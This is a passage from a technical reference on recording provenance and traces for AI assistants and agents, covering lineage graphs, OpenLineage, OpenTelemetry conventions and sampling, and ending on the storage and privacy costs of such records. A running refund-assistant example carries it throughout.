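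These additions share one graph with the ordinary parts of a workflow. The graph can include where each task ran, down to the processor, and what computing resources it used. This kind of detail would have helped with Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, but a customer who calls a hosted model can't record it for the provider's servers.

Souza and colleagues built the model into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, and tried it on a workflow that mimics one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In the workflow, a metal 3D printer builds a part layer by layer. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, and software scores them. An AI agent running on GPT-4o then chooses a setting for the next layer. The agent takes its earlier decisions into account, so a bad choice can affect every later layer.

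The evaluation consists of five example questions that users can answer from the graph. They can trace a decision back to the first sensor data, look up the options and reasoning behind it, and retrieve the prompt and response that led to a surprising choice. They can also follow a decision forward to later activities, or trace erroneous data back to its source and forward to whatever it reached. These examples show that the graph is connected and searchable. The paper doesn't measure whether people find the causes of bad decisions faster or more accurately with it, or how much the recording slows the workflow.

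For the fifth question, Souza and colleagues describe tracing back from a faulty decision to find its cause, but the trace returns everything upstream. Each layer adds six items: a sensor reading, a control result, a set of scores, a prompt, a response and a decision. Since every decision feeds into the next, a trace from layer 1,000 returns about 6,000 items. An investigator can find the cause among them only if it looks wrong on inspection, as an impossible sensor reading would, or if a test identifies it.

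Their first implementation also stores only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the model can store more, such as tool versions. An agent whose harness code had changed would have the same record before and after the change.

### Recorded links and inferred links

Wang and colleagues deal with this difficulty by separating links according to the evidence behind them. Their survey represents a run as a graph with two main kinds of node. Evidence units hold content, such as passages, prompts, tool outputs and answers. Execution units are events, such as a search or a tool call. Nine relations, grouped into four families, connect the nodes.

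| Relations | What they mean | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate, Update | The harness gave an item to a step, a step produced an item, or a new version replaced an old one in the same place | From the harness's log, though Update sometimes needs matching by hand or by a model |
| Derive | The content of one item is a transformation of the content of another | By comparing the contents, or from the agent's own report |
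| Trigger, Depend-on | Without the item or earlier step, a step would not have happened (Trigger) or would have gone differently (Depend-on) | By replay, ablation or similar tests; the harness can log Trigger when it starts the step itself |
| Support, Contradict, Invalidate | One item justifies another, conflicts with it, or makes it unusable from then on | By reading and judging; Invalidate also depends on timing and on which source has more authority |

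Use, Generate and Derive come from PROV. PROV has no equivalent of Support or Contradict, because it describes how things came about and does not compare their contents.

Each link also carries a label for its origin. An instrumented link comes directly from the running software. An inferred link comes from a person or model that examined the run afterwards, or from a test. A declared link is the agent's own report, such as a citation, and Wang and colleagues consider it the weakest. For example, the refund assistant cited the refund policy for its 14-day limit, which creates a declared Support link. An annotator who compares the texts would add an inferred Contradict link between the same two items.

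Wang and colleagues also define a projection, a step that produces a smaller graph for people who only want to check an answer against its evidence. It keeps the links in the Support and Derive families and drops the rest. It adds a "support candidate" link where content could have flowed from one item to another through a step of the run, but nobody has yet judged whether the first supports the second. In their worked example, the projection keeps seven of the 20 links and adds four candidates. One candidate shows that a memory entry which later proved false may have reached the final answer.

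The projection discards too much information to diagnose a regression, so the refund team needs the full graph. Different runs can have the same projection, so nobody can reconstruct a run from it. The projection also leaves out the model, which Wang and colleagues class as an actor rather than as evidence. If the shop's provider had changed only the model version, the projection would not show the change.

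The survey covers 71 works and finds three gaps. Few systems both record detailed provenance and use it for more than one or two purposes, such as debugging, verification and safety enforcement. None of the benchmarks in the survey's 25-entry catalog tests the full chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final action. None of the provenance and monitoring systems it compares is reported to protect its records against later changes, so readers have to trust whoever stores them.

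Because of the second gap, there is little evidence on how accurate these graphs are. Wang and colleagues propose measuring the share of real dependencies that a graph contains, but found no agreed definition of this measure. Their survey is also limited because they found the works by following citations from 15 starting points and rated them without an independent second rater. In addition, 17 of the 71 works are preprints, mostly in runtime enforcement and monitoring.

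### Why everything links to everything

Suppose the shop calculated its return limits with a database query that matches each order to its seller and each seller to a rule. The provenance of the headphones result would be a product of the rows for the order, the seller and the 30-day rule. The rule for outside sellers wouldn't appear in it, so an investigator would know, without running anything, that deleting that rule couldn't change the result.

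There is no such shortcut for a model call, because no one has rules that turn the model's arithmetic into a short expression showing which passages were needed together and which were alternatives. The arithmetic is known, at least to the provider, but a language model mixes information from all the earlier tokens as it computes each new one, so every input token is a possible cause of every output token. The only complete record of the dependencies would link the answer to the question, the prompt, the order details and both passages, as the list of used links already does.

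The problem grows when an agent takes many steps and sees its earlier steps each time. Each step then links to all the steps before it. In a run of T steps, the number of such links is

T(T − 1)/2

which is 1,225 for a run of 50 steps. Researchers in system security call this dependency explosion. They met it when tracing attacks through operating system logs, where a browser may have read thousands of files before it wrote a suspicious one, and the log links the new file to all of them.

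A "used" link into a model call means that the input was available to the call, not that it affected the output. Wang and colleagues distinguish Use from Depend-on for this reason. An investigator who merges the two will count everything the harness supplied as a cause.

More detailed logging doesn't solve the problem, because a team that recorded the position of every token in the model's input would still know only what was available to the model. Wang and colleagues advise a team with a limited budget to log whole steps and spend the rest on the ability to replay runs and on people who judge whether evidence supports a claim.

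Without algebra to show how inputs combine, an investigator using replay has to test the combinations. With ten passages in the input, removing each passage once takes ten tests, but trying every combination takes 1,024, and each test needs several runs. Removing single passages can also mislead. In the travel portal, the polynomial shows that the result needs either the bus tour or the boat tour, so deleting only one changes nothing. Similarly, if two passages both led a model to the same wrong answer, removing either one alone might change nothing, and the investigator could wrongly rule out both as causes.

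### What the graph can rule out

The graph can still rule out causes. By W3C's definition, an entity can't have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. If the shop's index contains 500 pages and the search returned passages from two of them, the text of the other 498 can't have misled the model in that call. That leaves two pages to test instead of 500.

The elimination depends on a complete record, so it can't rule out the provider's servers. An item's absence can also be the cause. If the new index had lost a page that explained the rules for headphones, no link in the graph of the wrong answer would point to that page. The team would notice the loss only by comparing that graph with the one from a week earlier.

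Such a comparison can also rule out a change as the cause of particular wrong answers. In the refund assistant, the index can affect an answer only through the passages that the search returns. If a question now gets a wrong answer but the search returned the same passages in the same order as before, the index change didn't cause the error. Suppose the team has 60 negative flips, and the passages and their order are unchanged in 45 of them. The team can then look for the cause of those 45 in the prompt, the model or the provider's servers, and needs to consider the index only for the other 15.

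This reasoning is weaker for an agent that writes its own search queries. A new prompt or model could change the query, so different passages would no longer indicate that the index caused the behavior change. Identical passages wouldn't rule out the index either, because the old index might have returned better passages for the new query.

The headphones question is among the 15 because the seller-terms passage was new. The team can test whether that passage caused the 14-day answer by replaying the model call without it, which doesn't require restoring the whole old index. If the answer mostly disappears, the team can add a Depend-on link from the model call to the passage and label it as inferred. If the answer stays, the new passage alone doesn't explain it, and the team can test the prompt and the model version next.

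## Tools that record lineage and traces

The refund team usually has to build its record from several tools, each covering part of the path from training data to an answer. Suppose the provider of support-model trained it further on a data table of past customer support conversations. The table below traces that data to the answer about the headphones. The shop's document index has its own history, which connects to the model's only when the assistant answers a question.

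| Stage | Kind of tool | What it usually captures by itself | What a developer usually adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider cleans the conversations | Pipeline lineage | The job, its times, and often the tables it read and wrote | A fixed version of the data |
| The provider trains the model | Experiment tracker | A run ID and times | The data version and any settings the tracker misses |
| The provider publishes the model | Model registry | A version number | The public name that customers will request |
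| The shop builds its index | Pipeline lineage | The job and its times | The pages it read and a snapshot ID |
| The assistant answers | Run-time tracing | The model's name, token counts and times | The prompt version, index snapshot and retrieved text |

### From conversations to a published model

The provider's first step might be a nightly job that removes names from the conversations and writes a clean training table. OpenLineage is an open standard for recording such jobs. Its *Object Model* defines a job as a process that reads or writes data, and a run as one occurrence of a job. The software that runs the job sends messages when a run starts and finishes, listing the datasets involved. A separate service combines these messages into a lineage graph.

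OpenLineage names a dataset by its location, so a training table keeps the same name when its contents change. An optional field records the dataset's version, but only if the data store defines versions itself, as the table format Apache Iceberg does with snapshot IDs. Another optional field records the Git commit of the job's code.

Apache Airflow, a scheduler for data jobs, can send OpenLineage messages for every kind of task. According to Airflow's *Supported classes*, these messages always include the task's run times, errors and place in the pipeline, but they include its datasets only for supported kinds of task. For a database query, Airflow can find the tables by parsing the query text. For a task that runs an arbitrary Python function, Airflow can't tell which datasets are used unless the function reads and writes through one of Airflow's own connectors.

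The shop's index build could easily be such a function. If it opens the policy pages with ordinary file commands, the lineage graph will show that the build ran but not which pages went into the index. A developer would have to declare the pages for the graph to include them.

Automatic capture also has bugs. The release notes for OpenLineage *1.53.0* (1 September 2026) list seven fixes to the SQL parser, which had missed tables that were read only in subqueries. Another fix stopped some read-only operations from appearing as writes. Graphs made with earlier versions may therefore lack real inputs or contain false outputs.

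The same release lets a job record exactly which inputs fed which outputs. Without that record, software reading the graph may link every input to every output, which gives six links for a job with three inputs and two outputs, even if only three are real. OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet* gives an example for single columns, in which the customer number in a table of active customers is an unchanged copy of the ID in the raw customer table.

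Unlike OpenLineage, which describes data without keeping a copy, DVC (Data Version Control) keeps one. It stores large files outside Git and puts a small file with their hash into Git, so an old commit identifies the exact data that went with it. DVC records a new version only when a developer tells it to. lakeFS (2025), a company with its own data versioning system, acquired DVC in November 2025 and took over its development. DVC is still open source and had reached version 3.67.1 by April 2026.

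The provider can record training with an experiment tracker such as MLflow. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents yProv4ML, a library that works alongside MLflow and writes its records in a W3C PROV format. yProv4ML records artifacts (such as source code and saved models), parameters (such as the learning rate), and metrics that change during training (such as the loss and GPU use). MLflow2PROV instead builds a PROV graph from a project's existing MLflow records and Git history. Neither tool can recover a data version that nobody recorded. If the training script logs only a file path and someone later overwrites the file, the record will point to the wrong data.

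ML Metadata is an older library that stores runs, artifacts and the links between them in a database. Kubeflow Pipelines, a system for running machine learning workflows, fills this database as a pipeline runs (Kubeflow, *ML Metadata*). Without such a system, developers write the entries themselves. The example in Cloud Native Now's *The Most Crucial Component in an ML Pipeline is Invisible* takes about 23 lines of code for one training step and its model. Kubeflow's 26.03 release still used ML Metadata, but Kubeflow may soon stop using it. HumairAK (2025) proposed moving the records into Kubeflow's own database in *feat(backend): Replace MLMD with KFP Server APIs*, and the proposal was still open in June 2026.

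When training ends, the provider adds the model to a registry, a catalog that gives each trained model a version number. MLflow includes a registry that can link a version to the run that produced it. The model gets the name support-model-0302 at deployment, and someone has to record which registry version that name refers to.

### Recording the answer

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover the last stage. A tracing library records each operation, such as a search or a model call, as a timed entry called a span. All the spans from one request share a trace ID. The conventions standardize the names of the fields on each span so that different products can read them.

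By default, the spans contain much less than the refund team needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells library authors not to record instructions, inputs or outputs, which are often sensitive and large, unless the user asks for them. The search query and the retrieved documents are optional too. With these defaults, a shop would know that a search ran before the headphones answer, but not that it returned the seller-terms page. For production systems with sensitive or large data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it on the span.

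The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are also still changing. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) reported that as of 21 August the conventions' new repository, in use since June, still listed them as in development and had no official release. Among earlier releases, version 1.37 renamed the provider field, 1.40 added a retrieval span, and 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens (Greptime, 2026).

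Libraries built for version 1.36 or earlier of OpenTelemetry's naming conventions are supposed to keep using the old names until a developer switches them over. Two services in the same company can therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss requests recorded under the other. Some products also use their own names. In the Vercel forum post *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, zxzinn (2025) pointed out that Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, put prompts and responses in fields beginning with "ai." instead of OpenTelemetry's "gen_ai.".

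Teams usually send their spans to a tracing product, such as Langfuse, which stores and displays them. Anhaia (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, notes that ClickHouse acquired Langfuse in January 2026, and advises teams to follow the standard so that they can change vendors. This is sensible, but names in the standard have changed, so teams should also record which version of the conventions each service uses.

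Flowcept, the provenance system that Souza and colleagues used for their 3D printing workflow, stores everything in two types of record. According to its *Data Schemas*, a workflow record contains the user and the computing environment, and a task record contains one step's inputs, outputs and timing. Model calls go into task records like any other step. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) print a task record from a chemistry workflow that calculates how much energy it takes to break a bond. The record, for a step that took 57 milliseconds, includes the two molecular fragments, the resulting energy, the machine's name and the processor load. It doesn't include the code version, which an investigator would have to find elsewhere.

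### Three ways to capture a record

These tools collect information in different ways. With code instrumentation, a developer adds recording commands to the application or installs a library that wraps existing functions. The recorder can then read any data the program has at that point. In the refund assistant, it can read the prompt's name and version before the harness merges the prompt with the customer's question.

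A trace covers only the code that someone instrumented. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, developers add spans by hand for tool calls that the automatic libraries miss. If a developer later adds a second search tool and forgets to add spans for it, the passages it returns can reach the model without appearing in the trace.

Passive observation collects information from services the application already uses. Flowcept has adapters that monitor MLflow, the message system RabbitMQ, SQLite databases and file systems. Airflow's parsing of database queries works similarly. Nobody has to change the application, so this method suits old code or code that another team owns. But it can't capture anything that stays inside the program. It could record that the index file changed on 10 March, but not which passages the harness put into a particular prompt.

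The third method is a proxy, a server that receives the application's requests, records them, and passes them on to the model provider. A proxy can cover every application in a company, whatever language it is written in. It records each request exactly as the application sent it, so its records show changes that a library might miss, such as a harness silently shortening a long history.

A proxy records the finished text but not how the application built it. It would record the refund assistant's instructions but not that they came from refunds v12, and the retrieved passages but not which index they came from. It also misses searches and tools that run inside the application, and any model call that goes directly to the provider.

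A proxy can cause a regression, for example by sending requests to a different provider when the usual one is busy. The application's own trace may not show this. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider's name on a span may be wrong, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and some pass them on to other providers' models.

A team can combine a proxy with instrumentation by having the application attach a request ID that the proxy also records. If the application and the proxy hash the request body in the same way, a mismatch shows that something changed the body on the way to the proxy.

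Software can try to reconstruct links between steps that nobody recorded. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents' logs, which list tool calls in order but rarely record which call used which earlier result. The system extracts identifying strings from each result, such as file names, URLs and storage IDs, and links the result to any later call whose arguments contain one of those strings. If the refund assistant looked up order 58213 and later issued a refund for order 58213, the system would link the lookup to the refund.

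The method treats weaker matches, such as a shared search term, only as candidate links. A language model then proposes corrections to the graph, and the system keeps these kinds of link distinct. Wu and colleagues marked 234 true links by hand in 10 logs to test the method, but so far they describe the results only as promising. The method can't recover an index snapshot or prompt version that was not logged.

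### Where the joins fail

Diagnosing a behavior change requires connecting the trace of an answer to records in other tools. Each tool creates its own identifiers, so this works only if someone stored one tool's identifier in another tool's record. Four of these connections often fail.

To link a trace to the exact prompt, the team needs a hash of the template, meaning the text before the harness fills in details such as the date or the customer's name. OpenTelemetry has a field for the prompt's name, but the name stays the same when someone edits the text. Many prompts include details that vary by request, so hashing the complete instructions would give almost every request a different hash.

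Linking a trace to the index snapshot is harder. OpenTelemetry's data source ID identifies the document store but not its contents on a given day. OpenTelemetry requires only an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so a trace with just those fields won't show an edit to the refund policy if the page keeps its ID. The search service should return the snapshot's identifier with each result. If the application copies the identifier from a settings file instead, some traces will be wrong while only some search servers have loaded the new index.

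Linking a trace to the resolved model version depends on the provider. OpenTelemetry recommends but does not require recording the name of the model that responded, if it is available. If the provider returns the alias it received, or a proxy drops the field, the shop can't tell whether support-model-0115 or support-model-0302 responded.

Finally, the trace should lead to the training run, so the provider needs a deployment record that connects the public model name to a registry version, the registry version to a run, and the run to a data version. The record should also include a hash of the weights on the servers, since engineers often compress or convert a model after training. The shop can't see any of these records, but a team that trains and serves its own model can keep them all.

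Published documentation is a poor substitute for the training record. *Workflow Cards* (2026) tested how well a language model could answer questions about the fine-tuning of five models. Its answers scored 0.611 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had the public descriptions of the models and data plus a summary of the training workflow, and 0.265 when it had only the public descriptions. The summaries were synthetic and 13 of the 33 questions were about the workflow itself, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how large it would be in real cases. Still, a drop is consistent with the fact that public descriptions rarely cover the details of a run.

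When an investigation needs all four joins, a failure in any one of them breaks the trace. If each join works for 95% of requests and the failures are independent, the team can trace only about 81% of its answers (0.95⁴) all the way back.

### A minimal record for each request

The record below, which is original to this reference, extends the one for the headphones answer so that the joins work. The last column shows how much of each row OpenTelemetry's attribute list covers.

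| Field | Value for the wrong answer | What it makes possible | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request ID and time | r-4471, 12 March, 14:02 | Connecting complaints, test grades and proxy logs | Trace ID and span times |
| Session ID and previous request | s-0982, none | Finding faults that depend on earlier messages or idle time | Session only |
| Model requested | support-model | Detecting the use of an alias | Yes |
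| Model that responded and response ID | support-model-0302, c-77e1 | Finding the deployment and training run | Yes |
| Prompt name and template hash | refunds v12, b94a | Retrieving the exact prompt | Name only |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | temperature 0.2, low effort | Comparing and repeating the call | Temperature, but not reasoning effort |
| Index snapshot hash | e6d0 (10 March) | Finding the index build and its pages | Data source only |
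| Retriever version | search 2.3 | Repeating the search | No |
| Passages, in order, with text hashes | refund-policy v6, 91ac; seller-terms v1, 0f3b | Checking whether the model received the same text | IDs and scores |
| Tool versions, with hashes of definitions and results | order-lookup 1.8, 3c58, a207 | Detecting changed tools and data | Full text, if switched on |
| Harness commit | 5f02 | Retrieving the code | Agent version |
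| Hashes of the full input and the answer | d41b, 68fe | Retrieving both texts and checking a replay | Full text, if switched on |
| Serving hardware and software | unknown | Comparing groups of servers | Server address only |

The missing field for reasoning effort matters because lowering that setting was one of the three causes of Claude Code's decline in 2026. The list includes a count of reasoning tokens, so a team using it might see the count drop without seeing the setting that caused it.

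The hashes in the table are shortened to four characters. A full SHA-256 hash, a common choice, has 64 hexadecimal characters. Four allow only 65,536 values, so different data would soon share a hash. The same data must also produce the same hash every time. Two programs can write the same settings in a different order or with different spacing, which would change the hash, so the team should choose one format before hashing.

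A hash can't be turned back into the text, so the team also has to store each text once, under its hash. A million requests that use refunds v12 can then share one stored copy of the prompt.

For the index, the build job can write a manifest, a list of every page with its hash, and hash the whole list together with the build settings:

index snapshot = H(build settings, ID₁, H(page₁), …, IDₙ, H(pageₙ))

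Here H is the hash function, and the job sorts the pages by ID first. The manifest should also contain the run ID from the pipeline lineage tool, but the hash should exclude it so that rebuilding an identical index gives the same snapshot. An edit to the gift-card page changes the snapshot's hash but not the hashes of the passages about refunds. The team needs the snapshot hash to find the index and the passage hashes to check whether a change could have affected a particular answer.

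Some values will always be missing, and the record should mark them as missing. The template in *Workflow Cards* puts a tilde wherever the recording software captured nothing. An empty field is ambiguous, because it could also mean that nobody looked for the value.

### Grouping the refund assistant's wrong answers

Suppose the shop's staff have checked 5,000 of the assistant's live answers from before, during and after the week of the changes. They stored each grade with its request ID in a table called `grades`, where `wrong` is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. This query groups the results by index snapshot and model version:

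```sql
SELECT index_snapshot, model_responded,
       COUNT(*) AS checked,
       SUM(wrong) AS wrong_answers
FROM requests JOIN grades USING (request_id)
GROUP BY index_snapshot, model_responded;
```

The new index went live first, then the new model, then the new prompt. The query returns three groups. The table adds the error rates and the combination that never ran.

| Index snapshot | Model that responded | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
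|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | support-model-0115 | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% |
| 10 March | support-model-0115 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 10 March | support-model-0302 | 2,000 | 165 | 8.3% |
| 2 March | support-model-0302 | 0 | – | – |

The query has to include correct answers so that error rates can be compared. More than a quarter of the wrong answers came from the old index and old model, but only because that combination answered many questions. A team that kept records only for complaints could not calculate these rates.

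If the shop had recorded only the alias, the last two groups that ran would have merged. The team would have seen 4.0% errors with the old index and 7.2% with the new one, and would probably have blamed the index. Recording the resolved model version keeps the two groups separate, and most of the rise then appears to come from the new model. The difference between their error rates, 5.0% and 8.3%, is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

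The model may still not be responsible, because the group with the new model contains answers from both prompts. Adding the prompt's template hash to the query splits that group:

| Prompt, with the new index and new model | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| refunds v11, hash 7c1e | 500 | 30 | 6.0% |
| refunds v12, hash b94a | 1,500 | 135 | 9.0% |

Now the largest step, 3 percentage points or about 2.3 standard errors, coincides with the new prompt. The step from the old model to the new one under the same prompt is 1 point, well within chance variation. As the record became more complete, the suspected cause changed from the index to the model, and then to the prompt.

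These comparisons are still between different customers on different days. If a sale brought in more questions about outside sellers just as refunds v12 went live, the error rate could have risen even without the new prompt. The new prompt also never ran with the old index or the old model, so its effect with either is unknown.

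## What recording costs in time, storage and privacy

The refund team could group its wrong answers by index, model and prompt only because it had a record for every answer. Keeping such records slows the system a little and takes up storage. The records also include what customers wrote, and this loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to reduce because the team needs that text to replay a case.

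### How much recording slows a system

The most detailed records cause the largest slowdown. Akinwale and Lee timed ProvQML, their system for tracking individual training examples, on a spam classifier with about 4,600 emails and 57 features. Training took 272.8 seconds on a quad-core machine, compared with 54 seconds for Radlog, a similar engine that records no provenance. This fivefold gap was the largest they found, and some of it may come from other differences between the two engines.

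Tracking a training run in less detail slows it down much less. *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019) tested ProvLake, which recorded the start and end of every batch while a neural network learned to identify geological structures. In one configuration, recording about 15,000 entries added 8.6 seconds (0.67%) to a 21.3-minute run.

*Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023) reports that Flowcept's overhead was near zero in most tests and 1.7% in the worst, which ran 100,000 one-second tasks on 1,680 processor cores. The test tasks only slept, leaving the processors free for Flowcept, so tasks that do real computation might slow down more.

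Some tools have no published overhead figure. Padovani and colleagues describe yProv4ML's overhead as minimal but don't report a measurement, and neither does their software paper, *yProv4ML* (2025). *LIMA* (Phani, Rath and Boehm, 2021) describes low overhead for a system that records individual operations in machine learning pipelines. The system also uses these records to recognize results it has already computed, which made some pipelines up to 12.4 times faster. A thesis on this kind of tracing, hosted by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, names high memory use as a drawback.

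Tracing adds little to the time an agent takes. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured 0.1% extra latency from OpenTelemetry tracing in agents doing tasks such as coding, research and customer service. In *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), recording a notebook assistant's requests added at most 25 milliseconds beyond the model call, and the delay grew with the number of simultaneous requests.

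*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports that an open-source recorder of agent runs adds about half a millisecond to each recorded call. Full recording also adds 4.56 seconds to a run, regardless of its length. This fixed delay matters for a short command but hardly at all for an agent that works for an hour. An earlier evaluation, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), did not detect a slowdown in complete agent runs. Recorded runs took 3.2% longer on average, but run times varied so much that the 95% confidence interval went from −10.5% to +16.9%.

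These percentages don't show which recorder is most efficient, because overhead is the time needed to make a record divided by the time the recorded step takes anyway. A database engine can process one training value in microseconds, while a language model often takes seconds to answer. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports that PoE, a system that checks an agent's actions against a policy and records them, adds about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. That is 65.9% of the time a minimal execution takes, but on batches of concurrent work the overhead is 4.4%. *ProvLight* (2023) found that ProvLake's overhead fell from 1.71% to 0.26% when tasks lasted five seconds instead of half a second, although the time added to each task rose from about 9 to 13 milliseconds.

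The table shows some of these results as times per record. The times for ProvQML and ProvLake are total times divided by the number of records.

| What one record covers | System | Normal time | Added time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value from one training example in one iteration | ProvQML | 2 microseconds | 8 microseconds | about 400% |
| The start or end of a training batch | ProvLake | 85 ms | 0.6 ms | 0.67% |
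| A minimal agent execution | PoE | 4 ms | 2.7 ms | 65.9% |
| A short call | NovaFabric | 11.5 ms | 0.4 ms | 3.6% |
| A longer call | NovaFabric | 102 ms | 0.55 ms | 0.5% |

ProvQML has the highest percentage overhead but the lowest overhead per record. Its total overhead is high because it makes 26 million records, one for each of 262,000 values in each of 100 iterations.

If the refund assistant makes four recorded calls during a three-second answer, and each record takes half a millisecond, recording adds less than 0.1% to the response time. Speed is therefore a weak reason not to record its calls. If the recorder fails, NovaFabric lets the agent carry on by default. This keeps the service running for customers but leaves gaps in the record, so the team should count missing records.

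### How much space the records take

Agents' traces are large mainly because they repeat themselves. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and the harness sends the whole context to the model every time. The number of input tokens is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000

but only 40,000 of them are new. At 4 bytes per token, a trace with every input in full takes 1.68 MB. If the team stores each piece once under its content hash, the trace takes 160 KB. For a million runs a day, that is 1.68 TB or 160 GB. In general, storing each piece once reduces the text of a run with T equal steps by a factor of (T + 1)/2.

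To get this saving, the harness has to hash each message or passage separately, because the complete input is different at every step. It also has to store a list of hashes for each step. In the example, these lists contain 210 hashes of 32 bytes each, which add about 4% to the 160 KB.

In the XPerf tests, a real coding agent sent its whole history with each call, and under light load the server had already processed 91% of the input, close to the 90% repeated share in the 20-step example. XPerf's traces, which contain every call's input in full, averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest was 27.46 MB.

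A record without the text is far smaller. *Proof of Execution* reports that a standard trace of eight events takes about 1.1 KB after compression, so a million traces a day would take about 1.1 GB. Including what the model read can make a trace 10 to 100 times larger.

The file format also affects how much storage is needed, particularly for training records with long series of numbers. Padovani and colleagues reduced a provenance file from 39.82 MB to 2.35 MB by moving its metrics from JSON text to NetCDF, a format for scientific data.

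### What each way of saving gives up

A team can save more by discarding records or parts of them, but it then loses the ability to diagnose some faults.

| Way to save | What the team keeps | What it may be unable to diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A fixed share of requests | Most individual complaints, and faults that affect few requests |
| Keeping failures | Requests with errors, poor grades or high costs | Wrong answers that no check caught |
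| Hashes without content | Proof that two inputs were the same or different | What the difference was, and anything that needs a replay of the lost text |
| Expiry | Recent requests | When a slow decline began, and how the system behaved before it |

Random sampling does the most damage when a fault affects a small share of requests, because the two shares multiply. If the system handles N requests, the fault affects a share q of them, and the team keeps a share s, then

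affected requests in the sample = N × q × s

Suppose the shop handles 100,000 requests a day and keeps 1% of them. A fault that affects every request leaves 1,000 affected records a day. A fault that affects 0.8%, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, leaves eight. If half of the affected answers are wrong, the standard error of the error rate measured from eight records is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) ≈ 0.18

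or 18 percentage points. With all 800 affected records, it would be 1.8 points. The team also doesn't know in advance which eight records belong together, so it has to find them by comparing many small groups.

Complaints are also hard to follow up, because each has only a 1% chance of having a stored trace. If 20 affected customers complain, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the team has no trace for any of them.

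Sampling each request separately also breaks up conversations. The team needs consecutive requests to diagnose a fault like Claude Code's caching bug, which depended on an earlier pause in the session. If the team sampled 1% of requests, it would keep both requests in a consecutive pair only once in 10,000 times. Sampling whole sessions avoids this.

*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes head sampling, which picks requests as they arrive, from tail sampling, which records everything and later keeps only the interesting traces. Head sampling will probably miss a rare fault because it picks requests before anyone knows which will go wrong. The paper reports that leading tracing systems keep as little as 0.001% of traces, which would be one a day for the shop. Its system, Hindsight, generates all the trace data but collects it from the servers only after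 software detects a symptom. This works for problems such as slow requests, where the symptom appears soon after the cause. A fluent answer with the wrong return limit produces no such symptom, and the customer may complain days later.

*Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends keeping all traces with errors, high costs or low evaluation scores, plus 1–5% of the healthy ones. To estimate error rates from this mix, the team must record what share of the healthy traces it kept. Of the 2,000 answers from the old index and old model, 80 were wrong. If the team keeps all 80 and 2% of the correct answers, or about 38, the error rate among the kept answers is 68%. Dividing 38 by 0.02 gives about 1,900 correct answers and brings the estimate back to 4%. This correction doesn't help with wrong answers that passed every check, because the team has discarded most of them as healthy.

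MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends not sampling when tracing language models and agents. Keeping the versions, settings and hashes for every request but the text for only a sample would take less storage. The refund team could then still run its grouping query on all its graded answers, but could replay only the cases with stored text.

The recorder in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) deletes records after 14 days by default unless someone marks them for keeping. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, records kept for 14 days would have gone back only to 15 August, ten days after the routing fault began. Engineers could still have compared groups of servers, but not behavior before and after the fault began. A team can reduce this loss by keeping a small sample of records from each version permanently.

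### Personal data in the record

A customer who asks about a refund may mention an illness or give a home address, and the order lookup adds a name and a list of purchases. Storing only hashes reduces the risk of exposing these details. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tracing tool that can record a hash of the model's input and a short preview, but the preview may contain personal data. Someone can also recover a short value, such as a five-digit order number, by hashing all 100,000 possibilities and comparing the results with the stored hash. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret value, prevents this as long as that value stays secret.

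Privacy conflicts most with diagnosis when a customer asks the shop to delete their data, as laws such as the EU's GDPR often allow. Deletion is supposed to make the customer's exact words unrecoverable, but a full replay needs them. Storing each piece of text only once makes deletion harder, because several traces may refer to the same piece. The team has to find every trace that uses it and decide whether another customer's record still needs it.

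A company can make each person's data erasable by encrypting it with a separate key and destroying the key when the person asks for deletion. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes an experimental version in NovaFabric. After the key is destroyed, the company could still see which prompt and index the assistant used, but could no longer replay the conversation. Companies must sometimes preserve records for a legal dispute, and while any such legal hold is active, NovaFabric postpones all erasures, including for people unconnected with the dispute.

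Redaction, which removes personal details before storage, only partly protects privacy. NovaFabric's scanner for passwords and other secrets looks for known patterns, so it can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format. A team should also check what its recorder actually stores, because in NovaFabric's October 2026 release, the capture levels called minimal and standard didn't reduce what the software recorded.

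Redaction can also remove the cause of a fault. The return limit for the headphones depends on who sold them, so replacing the seller's name with a placeholder could change the model's answer in a replay. Using the same placeholder for the same name throughout a trace at least lets an investigator link the steps that mention it. The coding agent in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) stores a marker for each redacted field but not the removed value, so an investigator can see that a value is missing.

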